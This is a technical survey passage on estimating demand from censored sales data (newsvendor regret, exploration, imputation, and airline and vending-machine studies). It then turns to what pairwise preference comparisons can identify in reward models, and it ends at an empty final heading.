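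That comparison uses the worst demand that fits the records, which can be far from the actual demand. Simulated demand in this test never exceeded 100, but M was 320, so the hedged order was about 238. At the simulation's costs of 9 per missing unit and 1 per surplus unit, ordering 238 costs about 188 a day on the simulated demand, while ordering 70, close to what Kaplan–Meier gives, costs about 66. The hedge is a good choice for a seller who really might face demand of 320, but it is expensive for one who picked 320 to be safe.

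### How much a few large orders add

Kumar and Mouchtaki calculated how much a shop gains by having sometimes stocked more. They scale demand so that its maximum is 1. Each unit of unmet demand costs 0.8 and each unsold unit costs 0.2, which gives a critical fractile of 0.8. The shop uses records from 50 days to choose one order. It stocked 0.8 on most of those days, but on a few exploratory days it stocked 1, which is always enough to reveal demand in full. For each number of exploratory days, Kumar and Mouchtaki found the demand distribution that maximizes the order's expected regret.

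| Exploratory orders among the 50 | Worst-case regret with Kaplan–Meier | Worst-case regret with Kumar and Mouchtaki's own rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.010 |

If the maximum demand is 100 units and costs are in dollars, the loss with Kaplan–Meier falls from $4.30 a day with no exploratory orders to $1.70 a day with five.

More days at the usual stock would help much less. Suppose nobody wants the product on half of all days, and on the other half customers want slightly more than 0.8. A shop that always stocks 0.8 sells out every other day. Because no higher sales are on record, the estimator assigns the weight of the sold-out days to the maximum demand, and the shop orders 1. That is about 0.2 too much, which at a cost of 0.2 per unit loses 0.04 a day. More days at 0.8 would show the same pattern, so even unlimited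 data of this kind can't bring the worst-case regret below 0.04, and 50 days already bring it to 0.043. A single exploratory order has an even chance of falling on a busy day, when it would show that demand is barely above 0.8. The estimator would then move the weight of all the sold-out days to that figure.

Kumar and Mouchtaki's rule picks at random among the recorded sales figures, zero and the maximum, with probabilities that depend on the pattern of sell-outs. They used linear programming to find the probabilities that minimize worst-case regret. With no exploratory orders, the rule's worst-case regret is about 0.032, which is also the unavoidable loss that Hssaine and Sinclair's formula gives for these costs if the shop has always sold out. A better estimator therefore can't lower it, but exploratory orders can. With five of them, the rule's worst-case regret is only 5.3 percent higher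 than the lowest that any rule could achieve with all 50 days fully observed.

Exploration also compares well with holding more stock every day. With 95 days at a stock of 0.7 and five at 1, Kaplan–Meier has about the same worst-case regret as with 100 days at 0.9, but the average stock is only 0.715, about a fifth less.

A shop that treats sales as demand benefits much less from exploration. It gives its few full observations no more weight than the rest, and at a usual stock of 0.7, adding ordinary days can raise the worst-case regret because they outnumber the exploratory ones. All these results assume that the shop knows the maximum demand and doesn't choose its exploratory days based on demand.

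### Ordering again and again

A shop that orders every day can use today's sales to choose tomorrow's stock. Besbes and Muharremoglu studied how its total regret grows over T days when unsold goods spoil overnight and demand follows the same unknown distribution every day. They found that this growth depends on whether demand is continuous, as for petrol, or comes in whole units, as for wedding cakes.

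| What the shop records | Continuous demand | Demand in whole units |
|---|---|---|
| Full demand | Regret grows with log T | Regret stays below a fixed limit |
| Sales only | Regret grows with log T | Regret grows with log T |
| Sales and a lost-sales indicator | Regret grows with log T | Regret stays below a fixed limit |

With continuous demand, a petrol station can tell from sales alone whether it should have ordered more or less. One more litre would have reduced the shortage cost if it ran out, and one litre less would have reduced the surplus cost if petrol was left over. Suppose a missing litre costs 3 and a surplus litre costs 1. The station can raise its order by three steps after each sell-out and lower it by one step otherwise, making the steps smaller over time. The increases and decreases balance when it sells out on one day in four, as the critical fractile of 0.75 requires.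 Huh and Rusmevichientong had already shown in 2009 that a rule of this kind keeps regret to the order of log T. The station never has to order more than it thinks best just to learn about demand.

Regret still grows because the station can't find the best order exactly. After t days, its error is typically proportional to 1/√t. Near the best order, the extra cost is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as 1/t. Total regret over T days therefore grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which grows like log T. This happens even if the station sees all demand, so censoring doesn't change the rate.

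For a baker who makes two wedding cakes a day with the same costs, a third is worth making if more than two customers want one on over 25 percent of days. The baker could make two a day for years without learning whether demand is that high. If the baker could see full demand, the chance of choosing the wrong number of cakes would fall exponentially with time, and the total loss would stay below a fixed limit.

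With sales data alone, the baker has to make a third cake now and then. Suppose each such day halves the chance of settling on the wrong number. Over 1,000 days, ten exploratory days reduce that chance to about one in 1,000, so the expected number of days with the wrong order is about one. Over a million days, 20 exploratory days keep that expected number at about one. The number of exploratory days needed grows with the logarithm of the time horizon, and Besbes and Muharremoglu prove that worst-case regret grows at least this fast under any policy. Their policy alternates long stretches at the current best estimate with short stretches at a larger order. The length of each short stretch is about the logarithm of the length of the long stretch before it. If the larger order also sells out too often, the policy raises it again.

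The lost-sales indicator removes the need for most of this exploration. If the baker makes two cakes and notes whether anyone asked for another, sales plus the indicator equal min(D, 3), where D is demand. The baker therefore learns as much as if three cakes had been on sale. Besbes and Muharremoglu call this free experimentation, since the baker doesn't have to bake the third cake.

The indicator adds only one cake to what the sales show, so if 30 customers a day want a cake, the baker still has to work up to that number. In simulations with an average demand of 15, Besbes and Muharremoglu found that counting the first few lost sales removed most of the remaining cost of censoring. They also found that the indicator becomes less valuable as the units get smaller. For example, the owner of a petrol station that has run out learns almost nothing from knowing that someone wanted another drop.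 This probably explains why, in Kumar and Mouchtaki's comparison of ordering rules, a rule that ignores the indicator had almost the same worst-case regret as Kaplan–Meier, which uses it. However, demand in that comparison could lie far above the usual stock.

The results for whole units assume that the best order is better than the alternatives by some margin. If a third cake would sell on almost exactly 25 percent of days, the baker may need a very long time to decide whether to bake it, even with full demand data. Regret can then grow with √T whether or not demand is censored.

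### The advice to stock more

Earlier Bayesian work on censored demand reached a similar conclusion. In these models, the shop starts with a belief about demand and updates it after each day's sales. Several papers, going back to 1982, found that the shop should order more than the quantity that minimizes expected cost for the current day.

Suppose the newspaper seller believes that demand is the same every day, with an 80 percent chance that it is 15 and a 20 percent chance that it is 40. For today alone, 15 is the best order, with an expected cost of 0.2 × 25 × 3 = 15. Ordering 16 raises the expected cost to 15.2, because the extra paper probably goes unsold. But it also reveals demand, which is 15 if one paper is left over and 40 if all 16 sell. From tomorrow on, the seller can order exactly the right number and save an expected 15 a day. Real demand varies, so one extra paper on one day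 would rarely reveal so much, but the seller still has to weigh a higher expected cost today against information that could lower later costs.

Besbes and Muharremoglu note that studies in which the shop has no prior beliefs had not found this need to stock more. Those studies either treated demand as continuous or gave the shop a lost-sales indicator, and in both cases ordinary orders provide the missing information. Their theorem shows that a shop with neither advantage should stock more on roughly log T out of every T days.

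### Why one large order teaches so much

Choosing among 40 possible stock levels resembles a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing one machine reveals nothing about the others, so the gambler has to try them all. Trying 40 machines ten times each takes 400 plays.

When a shop stocks 40 units, its sales also show what it would have sold at any smaller stock, so it can calculate that day's cost for every level up to 40. In ten days at that stock, it can learn as much about each smaller stock level as it would in ten days at that level. To estimate demand up to any level, it can combine the records from all the days on which it stocked at least that much. In Besbes and Muharremoglu's simulations, combining records lowered regret.

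Sales at one stock level show how a smaller stock would have done but not a larger one, so ten days at a stock of 20 don't show how a stock of 30 would have done. The cost of exploring is also limited, since buying 40 papers for one day costs the newspaper seller at most 25 extra. The hedged order of 24.4 can cost 9.4 a day for as long as the seller keeps it.

### When learning makes decisions worse

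Exploration helps only if the shop interprets its sales correctly. Airlines are a well-known example of what can go wrong. An airline that sells cheap and full-fare tickets for the same flight holds some seats back for full-fare passengers. Choosing how many to hold back is a newsvendor problem. Holding back one seat too many loses the airline a cheap fare, and holding back one too few loses it the difference between the two fares.

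An airline repeatedly runs a flight with 100 seats and fares of 70 and 100. Each time, 60 flexible customers book first, buying cheap tickets if they can and full-fare tickets otherwise. Then 20 business travellers book, who buy only full-fare tickets. The airline believes that full-fare demand doesn't depend on the supply of cheap tickets, so on each flight it reserves as many seats for full-fare customers as it sold at full fare on the previous flight. On the first flight, it reserves 90.

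| Flight | Seats held back | Cheap tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 7,700 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 7,100 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 6,500 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 6,200 |
| 5 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 6,200 |

On each of the first three flights, the airline sees that it held back too many seats and releases some. More of the flexible customers then buy cheap tickets, full-fare sales fall, and the airline releases more. It would have earned 8,000 by selling no cheap tickets. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) gives general conditions under which this spiral occurs.

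The methods for censored demand wouldn't help here. The plane never fills up, so full-fare tickets never sell out, and Kaplan–Meier would treat every sales figure as exact. One exploratory flight without cheap tickets wouldn't help either. It would sell 80 full-fare tickets, the airline would hold back 80 seats on the next flight and sell 60, and the decline would start again. The airline needs a model of how customers choose between the fares.

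An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), simulates a busier flight. It also has 100 seats, but averages 150 customers, of whom 50 buy only cheap tickets, 50 are flexible and 50 pay only full fare. The best policy holds back 95 seats. The airline wrongly assumes that there are no flexible customers and that 75 people want each kind of ticket, which would lead it to hold back 70. If it kept to 70, it would earn about 91 percent of what a plane full of full-fare passengers would bring. Instead, it starts at 100 and adjusts the number after every flight based on full-fare sales. In all ten simulated runs, the number fell towards its worst possible value, where the airline earns only about 70 percent, less than if it had ignored the sales data and kept to 70 seats.

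### Combining imputation and exploration

The methods in the previous section fill in missing demand but don't affect which data the shop collects next. Mukherjee, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control*, use imputation to decide when to explore. They first train a generative model on many past sales histories, so that it learns what demand tends to look like. The model then stays fixed, and the shop repeats these steps for each order:

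1. The model reads the product's sales so far and fills in each sold-out day with a random demand above that day's stock.
2. It generates demand for the days still to come.
3. The shop orders the quantity that would be best for this completed history.
4. The shop adds the new sales figure to the record.

The generative model explores because the values it fills in are random. For a sold-out day, it might fill in 13 on one occasion and 30 on another if the records fit both, and the 30 leads to a large order that tests whether demand is that high. EM fills in a single value, such as 14.6, so the same data always lead to the same order. As data accumulate, the generative model's filled-in values vary less, and so do its orders. This approach is a form of Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that chooses each action with the probability that it is best, given current beliefs.

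Mukherjee and colleagues prove that if the filled-in values followed the correct distribution, total regret would grow roughly with √T. A model that fills them in badly adds a penalty. The shop can't measure this penalty because it never sees the missing demand. It can only check how well the model predicts recorded sales. To relate the penalty to those predictions, the proof requires the shop to keep exploring even though it imputes missing demand, by placing the largest possible order with at least some fixed probability η each time. The guarantee weakens as η shrinks, and if η is zero, a model could predict every sale well and still be wrong about demand above the usual stock.

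The version that Mukherjee and colleagues tested may not meet this condition. It generates several completed histories, calculates the best order for each and uses the median. Taking the median makes the orders more stable but also removes many of the unusually large ones. The version places large orders in the first three rounds but isn't required to order the maximum after that.

It still performed well in simulations. Over 600 rounds, it matched Thompson sampling with a correct prior about demand and did much better than Thompson sampling with a wrong one. On retail data, its clearest gains came where stock had been lowest. Models that predicted recorded sales better generally led to lower regret, but this link was weaker and less regular when censoring was heavy. The theorem would suggest this, since heavily censored sales provide little evidence about whether the filled-in values are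 right.

*Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (Chen, Huang and Liu, 2026) studies a cloud provider that has to reserve computing capacity for generative AI before it knows how much its customers will need. If it reserves too little, it learns that demand was higher but not by how much. Its own forecast therefore determines which data it can learn from, and a forecast that is too low conceals the size of its error.

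A provider whose new data come only from periods without shortages will provably drift towards too little capacity, even if it keeps using older, complete data. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the provider starts with the correct average of 50 as its capacity. Demand averages 25 in periods without a shortage, so if the provider gives old and new data equal weight, its next estimate is 37.5. At that capacity, the new average is 18.75 and the estimate falls to 34.4. It eventually settles at 33.3, where two thirds of all periods have a shortage. Without the old data, it would keep falling towards zero.

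Their remedy also starts from imputation. After a shortage, the system estimates the unmet demand with the same normal-distribution formula that EM uses and treats it as a cost. It then multiplies this cost by a factor that grows with the number of consecutive shortages. The growing cost pushes a provider that keeps running short to reserve more, until it has enough capacity to observe demand again. The system also adds a larger safety margin when its forecast is less certain.

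Chen, Huang and Liu tested this on records from Alibaba's cloud service. Removing the estimated cost of shortages increased the average gap between capacity and demand by 55 to 115 percent, depending on the dataset, and removing the growing factor increased it by 40 to 113 percent. On one set of memory-use records, the combined cost of shortages and surpluses was 2.4 for the full system and 15.0 for a version that used Thompson sampling instead. On another dataset, a version with a different forecasting model had a lower cost than the full system, 4.3 compared with 5.4. Chen, Huang and Liu also treated recorded use of memory and processors as the true demand. If Alibaba's capacity limited that use, the records were censored before the experiment began.

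## Evidence from vending machines, airlines and shops

Researchers can check a demand estimate in a simulation because they set the true demand themselves. In a real shop nobody knows the true demand, so it is hard to tell how much a correction matters and harder to tell whether it is right. Several researchers have studied vending machines, where these problems are simpler because prices rarely change, there is no stock room, and each product is either in the machine or missing.

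### Drink and snack machines

Anupindi, Dada and Gupta (1998), in *Estimation of Consumer Demand with Stock-Out Based Substitution*, used daily records from drink machines in a Midwestern American city, all selling the same six brands. The records did not show when a brand sold out, so they treated that time as a hidden quantity and used EM to estimate demand for each brand. Estimates from raw sales were biased even for brands that rarely sold out, because those brands gained customers when others sold out. Customers also switched between some brands more readily than between others.

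This method estimates a separate sales rate for each combination of brands in stock. Six brands allow 63 combinations, too many to estimate from the data, so the model needed extra restrictions. *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2008) points out another limitation: the method can only put bounds on sales for a combination that never occurred. The paper instead uses choice models related to the multinomial logit, which can predict sales for any combination.

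Conlon and Mortimer used data from 54 snack machines at Arizona State University, which reported sales and stock wirelessly about every four hours during the spring semesters of 2003 and 2004. Most products were unavailable no more than a few percent of the time, but chocolate donuts were unavailable about a fifth of the time. Conlon and Mortimer estimated demand in three ways. In the first, they treated every product as always in stock. In the second, they dropped the four-hour periods in which a product ran out at an unknown moment. In the third, they kept those periods and used expectation-maximization (EM) to divide the sales into those before and after the product ran out.

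The table gives results for a busy machine with 35 products, from the 2010 revision of their paper. Each range covers two versions of the choice model. The last row is for a week in which the two best-selling products in each of five categories are missing.

| Estimate | Everything treated as in stock | Unclear periods dropped | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly sales of a full machine | 244–245 | 229 | 250–252 |
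| Customers who buy something else when their choice is missing | 30–35% | 3–10% | 25–36% |
| Weekly profit lost when ten top products are missing | $33–36 | $45–47 | $36–40 |

Dropping the unclear periods distorted the results most. It removed only 8 percent of the assumed customers, but often from busy periods. Predicted sales were 6 to 7 percent lower than when sell-outs were ignored. The model also predicted that hardly anyone would switch to another snack, so it overstated the cost of missing products.

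EM raised predicted sales by only about 2.5 percent, and most of the increase came from a few products. Predicted weekly sales of chocolate donuts rose from about 9 to 11, while those of Snickers, which were missing less than 1 percent of the time, barely changed. The estimated loss from missing products rose by 8 percent in one version of the choice model and 12 percent in the other. Conlon and Mortimer consider this significant for an industry with profit margins below 4 percent.

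The choice model mattered about as much as the correction. With EM, the two versions put the total weekly loss at $35.62 and $40.40, a difference of 13 percent. For chips alone, the correction brought their loss estimates closer together, from $2.41 and $10.22 to $10.32 and $11.32. It had the opposite effect for chocolate, where the estimates had nearly agreed.

These comparisons show how much EM changes the estimates, but not whether it makes them more accurate, because nobody observed the missing demand. Nobody counted the people who walked past without buying either, so Conlon and Mortimer assumed about 467, 1,400 or 4,200 potential customers a week, depending on how much a machine sold. The EM results look more plausible in some respects. Without the correction, one version of the model predicted that people would buy fewer of the remaining pastries when the two most popular ones ran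 out.

### Airline and hotel bookings

Weatherford and Pölt's simulations favoured EM over simpler corrections. Using an airline's reservation data, they also calculated that replacing a common industry method with a better one would raise revenue by 0.5 to 1 percent, according to *A Comparison of Unconstraining Methods to Improve Revenue Management Systems* by Crystal, Ferguson and colleagues. Where capacity was full, EM raised revenue by 2 to 12 percent.

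Crystal and colleagues ran their own simulation of 100 nights of hotel bookings, so they knew the true demand. One of their five methods was new. It tracks the pace of bookings until a hotel reaches its limit, then projects that pace forward to the date of the stay. The table shows the average error in estimated mean demand across three booking patterns.

| Method | 20% of nights censored | 60% censored | 98% censored |
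|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.67% | 1.96% | 4.35% |
| Projection detruncation | 0.24% | 1.11% | 3.07% |
| Life tables, a relative of Kaplan–Meier | 0.17% | 1.19% | 2.81% |
| Projecting the booking pace | 0.10% | 0.33% | 1.29% |
| EM | 0.07% | 0.30% | 0.87% |

The averaging method replaces the bookings on a censored night with the average from uncensored nights, if that average is higher. If every night has the same limit, the method changes nothing, because demand stayed below the limit on the uncensored nights and their average is therefore never higher.

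Even so, its errors look small, because simulated demand averaged 698 and typically varied by only about 26. With 60 percent of nights censored, treating bookings as demand would underestimate the average by about 2 percent. When Crystal and colleagues reduced average demand to 19, the errors were much larger. At that level, demand typically varies by more than a fifth of its average, so a booking limit can hide a much larger share of it. A method that does well on large hotels or popular flights may do badly on products that sell a few units a day.

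Crystal and colleagues also tested the two best methods, EM and the projection method, on real demand. Staff at a hotel and casino had carefully recorded the requests they turned away on 12 Friday nights. The researchers resampled these nights to create 1,000 booking histories for each of four groups of guests, then imposed their own booking limits. With half the histories censored, both methods estimated mean demand to within 1 percent. With three quarters censored, the errors were 1.7 percent for EM and 4.9 percent for projection. Errors in the standard deviation were much larger, at 15 and 24 percent, which matters most at high critical fractiles.

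In a simulation of the effect on revenue, a manager revises the booking limits after every ten Fridays. In one test, the manager starts by holding back too many rooms for high-spending guests. With either correction method, revenue rises from 95.5 percent of the best possible to almost 100 percent after one revision. Without a correction, it falls with each revision, as in the spiral-down.

In another test, the manager held back too few rooms, and the three highest-spending groups always reached their limits. Without correction, revenue never rose above its starting point of about 89 percent of the best possible. EM imputation could not run at first, because it needs at least one night on which demand stayed below the limit. Crystal and colleagues therefore explored by raising the limits by 10 percent every ten Fridays until such a night occurred. With EM, revenue then soon rose above 99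 percent. The projection method could start at once, because it uses the bookings made before each limit took effect, but revenue levelled off at just over 98 percent.

The requests in this study came from real guests, but the limits and the revenue were simulated. Crystal and colleagues also assumed that a guest refused in one group would not book in another. They consider this realistic for a casino, where a guest's rate depends on gambling habits, but less so for airlines. They note that only real-world trials could show what the industry would gain.

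### Testing imputed values on known sales

*FreshRetailNet-50K* contains 50,000 series of hourly sales from 898 stores in 18 Chinese cities in the spring of 2024. Stores usually restock at 6 a.m., when fewer than 2 percent of products are out of stock, but by 8 p.m. the share has risen to 26 percent. Because demand during sold-out hours is unknown, the researchers tested seven imputation models on hours when the products were in stock. They hid the sales for some of these hours, in patterns resembling real sell-outs, and had the models fill them in.

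The most accurate model, TimesNet, made errors that added up to 27.6 percent of actual sales, but they mostly cancelled out, so its total was 1.4 percent too high. The least accurate model underestimated the total by 60 percent.

The researchers then trained forecasting models on either raw sales or sales with the sold-out hours filled in. They judged the forecasts only on periods without sell-outs. The table shows the results for one forecasting model, with TimesNet filling in the sold-out hours. A negative bias means the forecasts were too low.

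| Products | Error, raw sales | Bias, raw sales | Error, filled-in sales | Bias, filled-in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.8% | −7.4% | 29.0% | +2.6% |
| Fast sellers | 28.0% | −11.5% | 23.0% | +0.9% |
| Slow sellers | 37.0% | −1.7% | 37.3% | +7.8% |

Filling in the gaps clearly improved forecasts for fast sellers, but it made those for slow sellers slightly less accurate, replacing a small underestimate with a larger overestimate. When a product often sells nothing for hours, its sales data contain little information for a model to use.

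An imputation model's score on the hidden hours was also an unreliable guide to the forecasts made from its output. Another imputation model, iTransformer, underestimated sales in those hours by 21 percent. Yet the same forecasting model had an overall bias of 0.6 percent when trained on iTransformer's output, compared with 2.6 percent when trained on TimesNet's, and its accuracy was about the same.

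The hidden in-stock hours also cannot be used to test the assumption that demand in sold-out hours resembles demand in similar in-stock hours. Suppose customers want an average of 6 units per in-stock hour and 9 per sold-out hour, with the same price, weather and time of day. A model that always fills in 6 would show no bias on the hidden hours, however many were hidden, but it would miss a third of demand in the sold-out hours.

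Reward models face the same problem. Developers can hold back some of the raters' choices and check whether the model predicts them, but raters made those choices about shown outputs too. A high score is good evidence of the model's accuracy on similar outputs, but much weaker evidence of its accuracy on the unshown outputs a newly trained policy might write.

The dataset's creators also used a test that does not require hiding any sales, which was to calculate the correlation between a product's demand and its sell-outs. With raw sales as the measure of demand, the correlation was −0.57, because sales drop when the shelf is empty. With TimesNet it was 0.07, which they interpret as success. But zero may be the wrong target because, by their own analysis, rain both leads people to order groceries online and increases sell-outs. Real demand could therefore be higher when sell-outs are common,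 in which case a correlation near zero would mean that the model still fills in too little of the missing demand.

### Counting lost sales and removing products on purpose

Cigarette machines in one European city record missed demand almost directly. Customers cannot see what is inside, so they learn that a brand has run out only by pressing its button, and the machine records the press. Casas, Martinez-Jerez and Perrone (2025), in *Demand Steering Through the Smokescreen of Stockouts*, analysed 261 of these machines over four years. The average machine sold 16 packs a day and recorded four presses for missing brands. Adding these figures would overstate the number of customers, because someone who presses for a missing brand and then buys another is counted twice.

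In the raw data, brands with higher profit margins ran out more often. But when Casas and colleagues compared brands with the same total demand, counting both purchases and presses for missing packs, the higher-margin brands ran out less often, apparently because retailers took more care to restock them. Machines with more competitors nearby also had fewer sell-outs. Casas and colleagues conclude that some retailers deliberately let cheap brands run out, because many customers will buy a more expensive one if no other shop is close. For most of the 15 brands studied, at least half of the customers who found their brand missing switched to another major brand in the same machine.

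This evidence complicates Conlon and Mortimer's study of snack machines, in which they treat each sell-out as random once the starting stock is known. Deliberately low stock doesn't by itself bias an estimate if the analyst knows the stock level, but the estimate is biased if the retailer also acts on information about demand that the analyst lacks, such as news of a concert next door.

Button presses could also test EM directly. An analyst could estimate missed demand from sales and availability alone, then compare the estimates with the recorded presses. The two would not match exactly, since an annoyed customer may press twice and a regular who knows the brand is missing may not press at all. But the test would cover the hours that the hidden-sales test leaves out.

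Another way to learn about substitution is to deliberately remove products. In *Efficiency and Foreclosure Effects of Vertical Rebates* (2021), Conlon and Mortimer report a field experiment that removed Mars products from snack machines to evaluate a rebate Mars paid a retailer for reaching a sales target. The rebate's effect depends on substitution, because a retailer loses less from an empty Mars slot if customers buy another company's snack instead. Using the experiment and a model of customers' choices, Conlon and Mortimer found that the rebate was designed to exclude a competing product.

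Deliberately removing a product can reveal more about substitution than an accidental sell-out. Suppose a machine normally sells 15 Twix bars a day. During exams it runs out of Snickers, and the next day it sells 24 Twix. If exams brought 50% more people past the machine, it would have sold 22 or 23 Twix anyway, so only one or two of the nine extra sales came from customers switching. If the owner instead tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to remove the Snickers, busy days will be split about equally between days with Snickers and days without. The difference in average Twix sales between the two groups then measures switching.

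An owner can also remove products that rarely run out. In the Arizona data, the two best-selling products, Snickers and Twix, were each missing less than 1 percent of the time, so accidental sell-outs provided little evidence about what their customers would buy instead. The time of a planned removal is known, so the analyst doesn't need EM to work out which sales came before it. However, a removal only shows how customers choose among products that the machine already sells. The owner has to stock a new product to find out whether customers would buy it.

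## Theorems on reward models: what comparisons of shown outputs can identify

Preference data need not be biased by the omission of outputs that raters never saw. A rater who sees outputs A and B and picks A has fully answered the question, and leaving out output C doesn't make that answer less accurate. By contrast, a shop that treats sales as demand underestimates demand because its sales on sold-out days fall short of what customers wanted to buy. Bias can still arise in preference learning if a shared model extrapolates from shown outputs to others, if the judgments affect what developers show or record, or if training selects the outputs that the reward model overestimates.

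### When the choice of outputs is harmless

Take one prompt and give every possible output its own score, with nothing linking one score to another. Each comparison then contributes two factors to the probability of the whole record:

P(this pair is shown) × P(this choice, given the pair and its rewards).

If developers pick the pairs without regard to how raters will judge them, the first factor doesn't depend on the rewards. The same scores make the record most probable with or without it, so developers can ignore it when they fit the reward model.

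If developers show A with B 900 times and B with C 100 times, raters might choose A over B 657 times and B over C 73 times, or 73 percent each time. The Bradley–Terry model then puts A one point above B and B one point above C, and it predicts that A would beat C 88 percent of the time, although no rater saw that pair. If the developers had shown the first pair 100 times and the second 900 times, they could expect the same scores, with more uncertainty about the gap between A and B and less about the gap between B and C. Whatever the mix, more judgments shrink the errors towards zero. Developers can even choose pairs based on raters' earlier choices, for instance by showing the current favourite more often. The probability of showing a pair then depends on the choices already recorded but, given those choices, still not on the unknown rewards.

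If raters never see an output, its score appears nowhere in the calculation. The recorded choices are equally probable whether that score is −10 or 10, so the output's reward is undetermined. Shown outputs can have a similar problem. If raters compare A only with B, and C only with D, then adding 5 to the scores of both C and D changes no predicted choice. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) notes that estimating separate scores requires comparisons that link all the outputs into one connected network.

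This result assumes that all raters share one reward scale. Suppose 40 percent of raters rank three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, 35 percent rank them B, C, A, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 65 percent of the time, B beats C 75 percent of the time, and C beats A 60 percent of the time. Developers who show only the first two pairs will rank A first and C last, while those who show only the last two will rank B first and A last. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) used Pew opinion polls to measure how far the mix of pairs would have to shift before a ranking changed. On many questions, different groups answered so similarly that a single reward scale would probably have been good enough.

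### How a shared model extrapolates

In practice, a reward model has to score texts that nobody has judged, so it computes scores from features that texts share instead of giving each text a separate score. Suppose raters prefer a 200-word answer to a 100-word one 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of one point. A reward that is linear in length then rises by 0.01 per word. It scores a 600-word answer four points above the 200-word one and predicts that raters would prefer the longer one 98 percent of the time, regardless of their actual preference.

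Another formula fits the same choices equally well. If L is the length in words, a reward of −(L − 300)² / 30,000 peaks at 300 words and also gives the 200-word answer a one-point lead over the 100-word one. But it predicts that the 600-word answer would beat the 200-word one only 6.5 percent of the time. More comparisons between 100 and 200 words can't show which formula is right, just as the shop couldn't tell whether demand above its largest stock was normal or lognormal.

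With a shared model, the choice of outputs can also bias the scores of outputs that raters did see, even if every recorded judgment is accurate. Suppose the second formula is true and developers fit a straight line. If they show answers of 100 and 200 words, the fitted score rises by 0.01 per word. If they show answers of 400 and 500 words, it falls by 0.01 per word, because the shorter answer now wins 73 percent of the time. If they show both pairs equally often, the fitted score doesn't change with length.

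Extrapolation can also succeed. Suppose being concise adds one point to an answer and being polite adds another. The reference policy writes answers that are neither, only concise, only polite, or both, each a quarter of the time, but raters see only the first three kinds. The reward model learns from their choices that each quality is worth a point, so it correctly gives two points to an answer with both. If β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1, training raises the share of these unshown answers from 25 to 53 percent and makes all three shown kinds rarer. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO can behave this way. This would explain why DPO sometimes improves a model while lowering the probability of both the chosen and the rejected outputs. The prediction would fail if raters disliked the combination, perhaps because short polite answers seemed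 insincere.

Zhu and colleagues show what such a model can learn when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. With n comparisons, the typical error in reward differences between shown outputs is roughly proportional to √(d/n). This error bound applies only to features on which the two outputs in a pair differ. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the weight for politeness remains undetermined even after thousands of comparisons.

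Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out three assumptions that together let recorded choices stand in for the choices raters would make about any other pair:

- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the rater would make for that prompt and pair.
- **Unconfoundedness:** no unrecorded factor influences both which texts a rater sees and which texts the rater prefers.
- **Positivity:** every prompt and pair of outputs has some chance of being shown.

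Positivity cannot realistically hold for language, because most possible texts will never appear. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with latent positivity, which requires only that every combination of the features that matter has some chance of appearing. This works if those features capture everything about a text that affects its reward, but the requirement is still hard to meet. Complete answers are usually long, for example, so raters seldom see one that is both complete and succinct. In the example with concise and polite answers, latent positivity failed, and the model was right only because the effects of the two qualities on reward were in fact additive.

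To test how much this matters, they took answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores truthfulness and instruction-following from 0 to 5. They simulated raters whose reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and hid both scores from the reward model. They then varied the correlation between the two features in the training data and tested each model on new answers, both where the correlation was the same and where it was negative.

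| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Random guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. A developer who tested only on answers like those in the training data would see accuracy fall by less than two points as the correlation rose, while accuracy on the other answers fell by almost seven. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row is the closest to ordinary practice. All combinations of the two features could still occur in these datasets, so a large enough sample would in principle separate them. The drops in accuracy come from having few examples of the rarer combinations.

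Their other case study removed the overlap. It used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and others judged harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Other researchers had added synthetic judgments that applied the opposite standard to each kind of prompt. When every training prompt matched its rater's standard, as in the original data, three different model designs all scored just below 55 percent on mismatched cases, such as the helpfulness of replies to provocative prompts. All three became more accurate on these cases when the training data included some of them. The design that kept information about the rater's standard out of the model's representation of the text gained the most, but it too needed some overlap to do well.

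### When the record depends on the judgment

The argument for harmless selection fails if a judgment affects its own chance of being recorded. Suppose A beats B 73 percent of the time, and a data-cleaning step discards half of the choices that disagree with an older reward model, which favours A. All of A's wins remain but only half of B's, so A wins 84 percent of the recorded comparisons. The estimated reward difference is 1.69 when the true difference is 1. In general, if the developers keep a share k(A) of A's wins and a share k(B) of B's, the estimate is too high by

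log(k(A) / k(B)).

More data of the same kind won't reduce this error. Of the ways bias can enter preference data, this is the most similar to sales records for a product that sells out, where demand itself determines whether the record is complete. Those records understate demand, whereas this error can go in either direction.

The same problem can affect which outputs people see. If a chatbot offers a second reply only to users who reject the first, only people who already dislike the first will compare the two, so the second will look better than it would to users in general. Feedback from deployed chatbots is especially likely to contain this kind of selection.

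### Why training finds overestimated outputs

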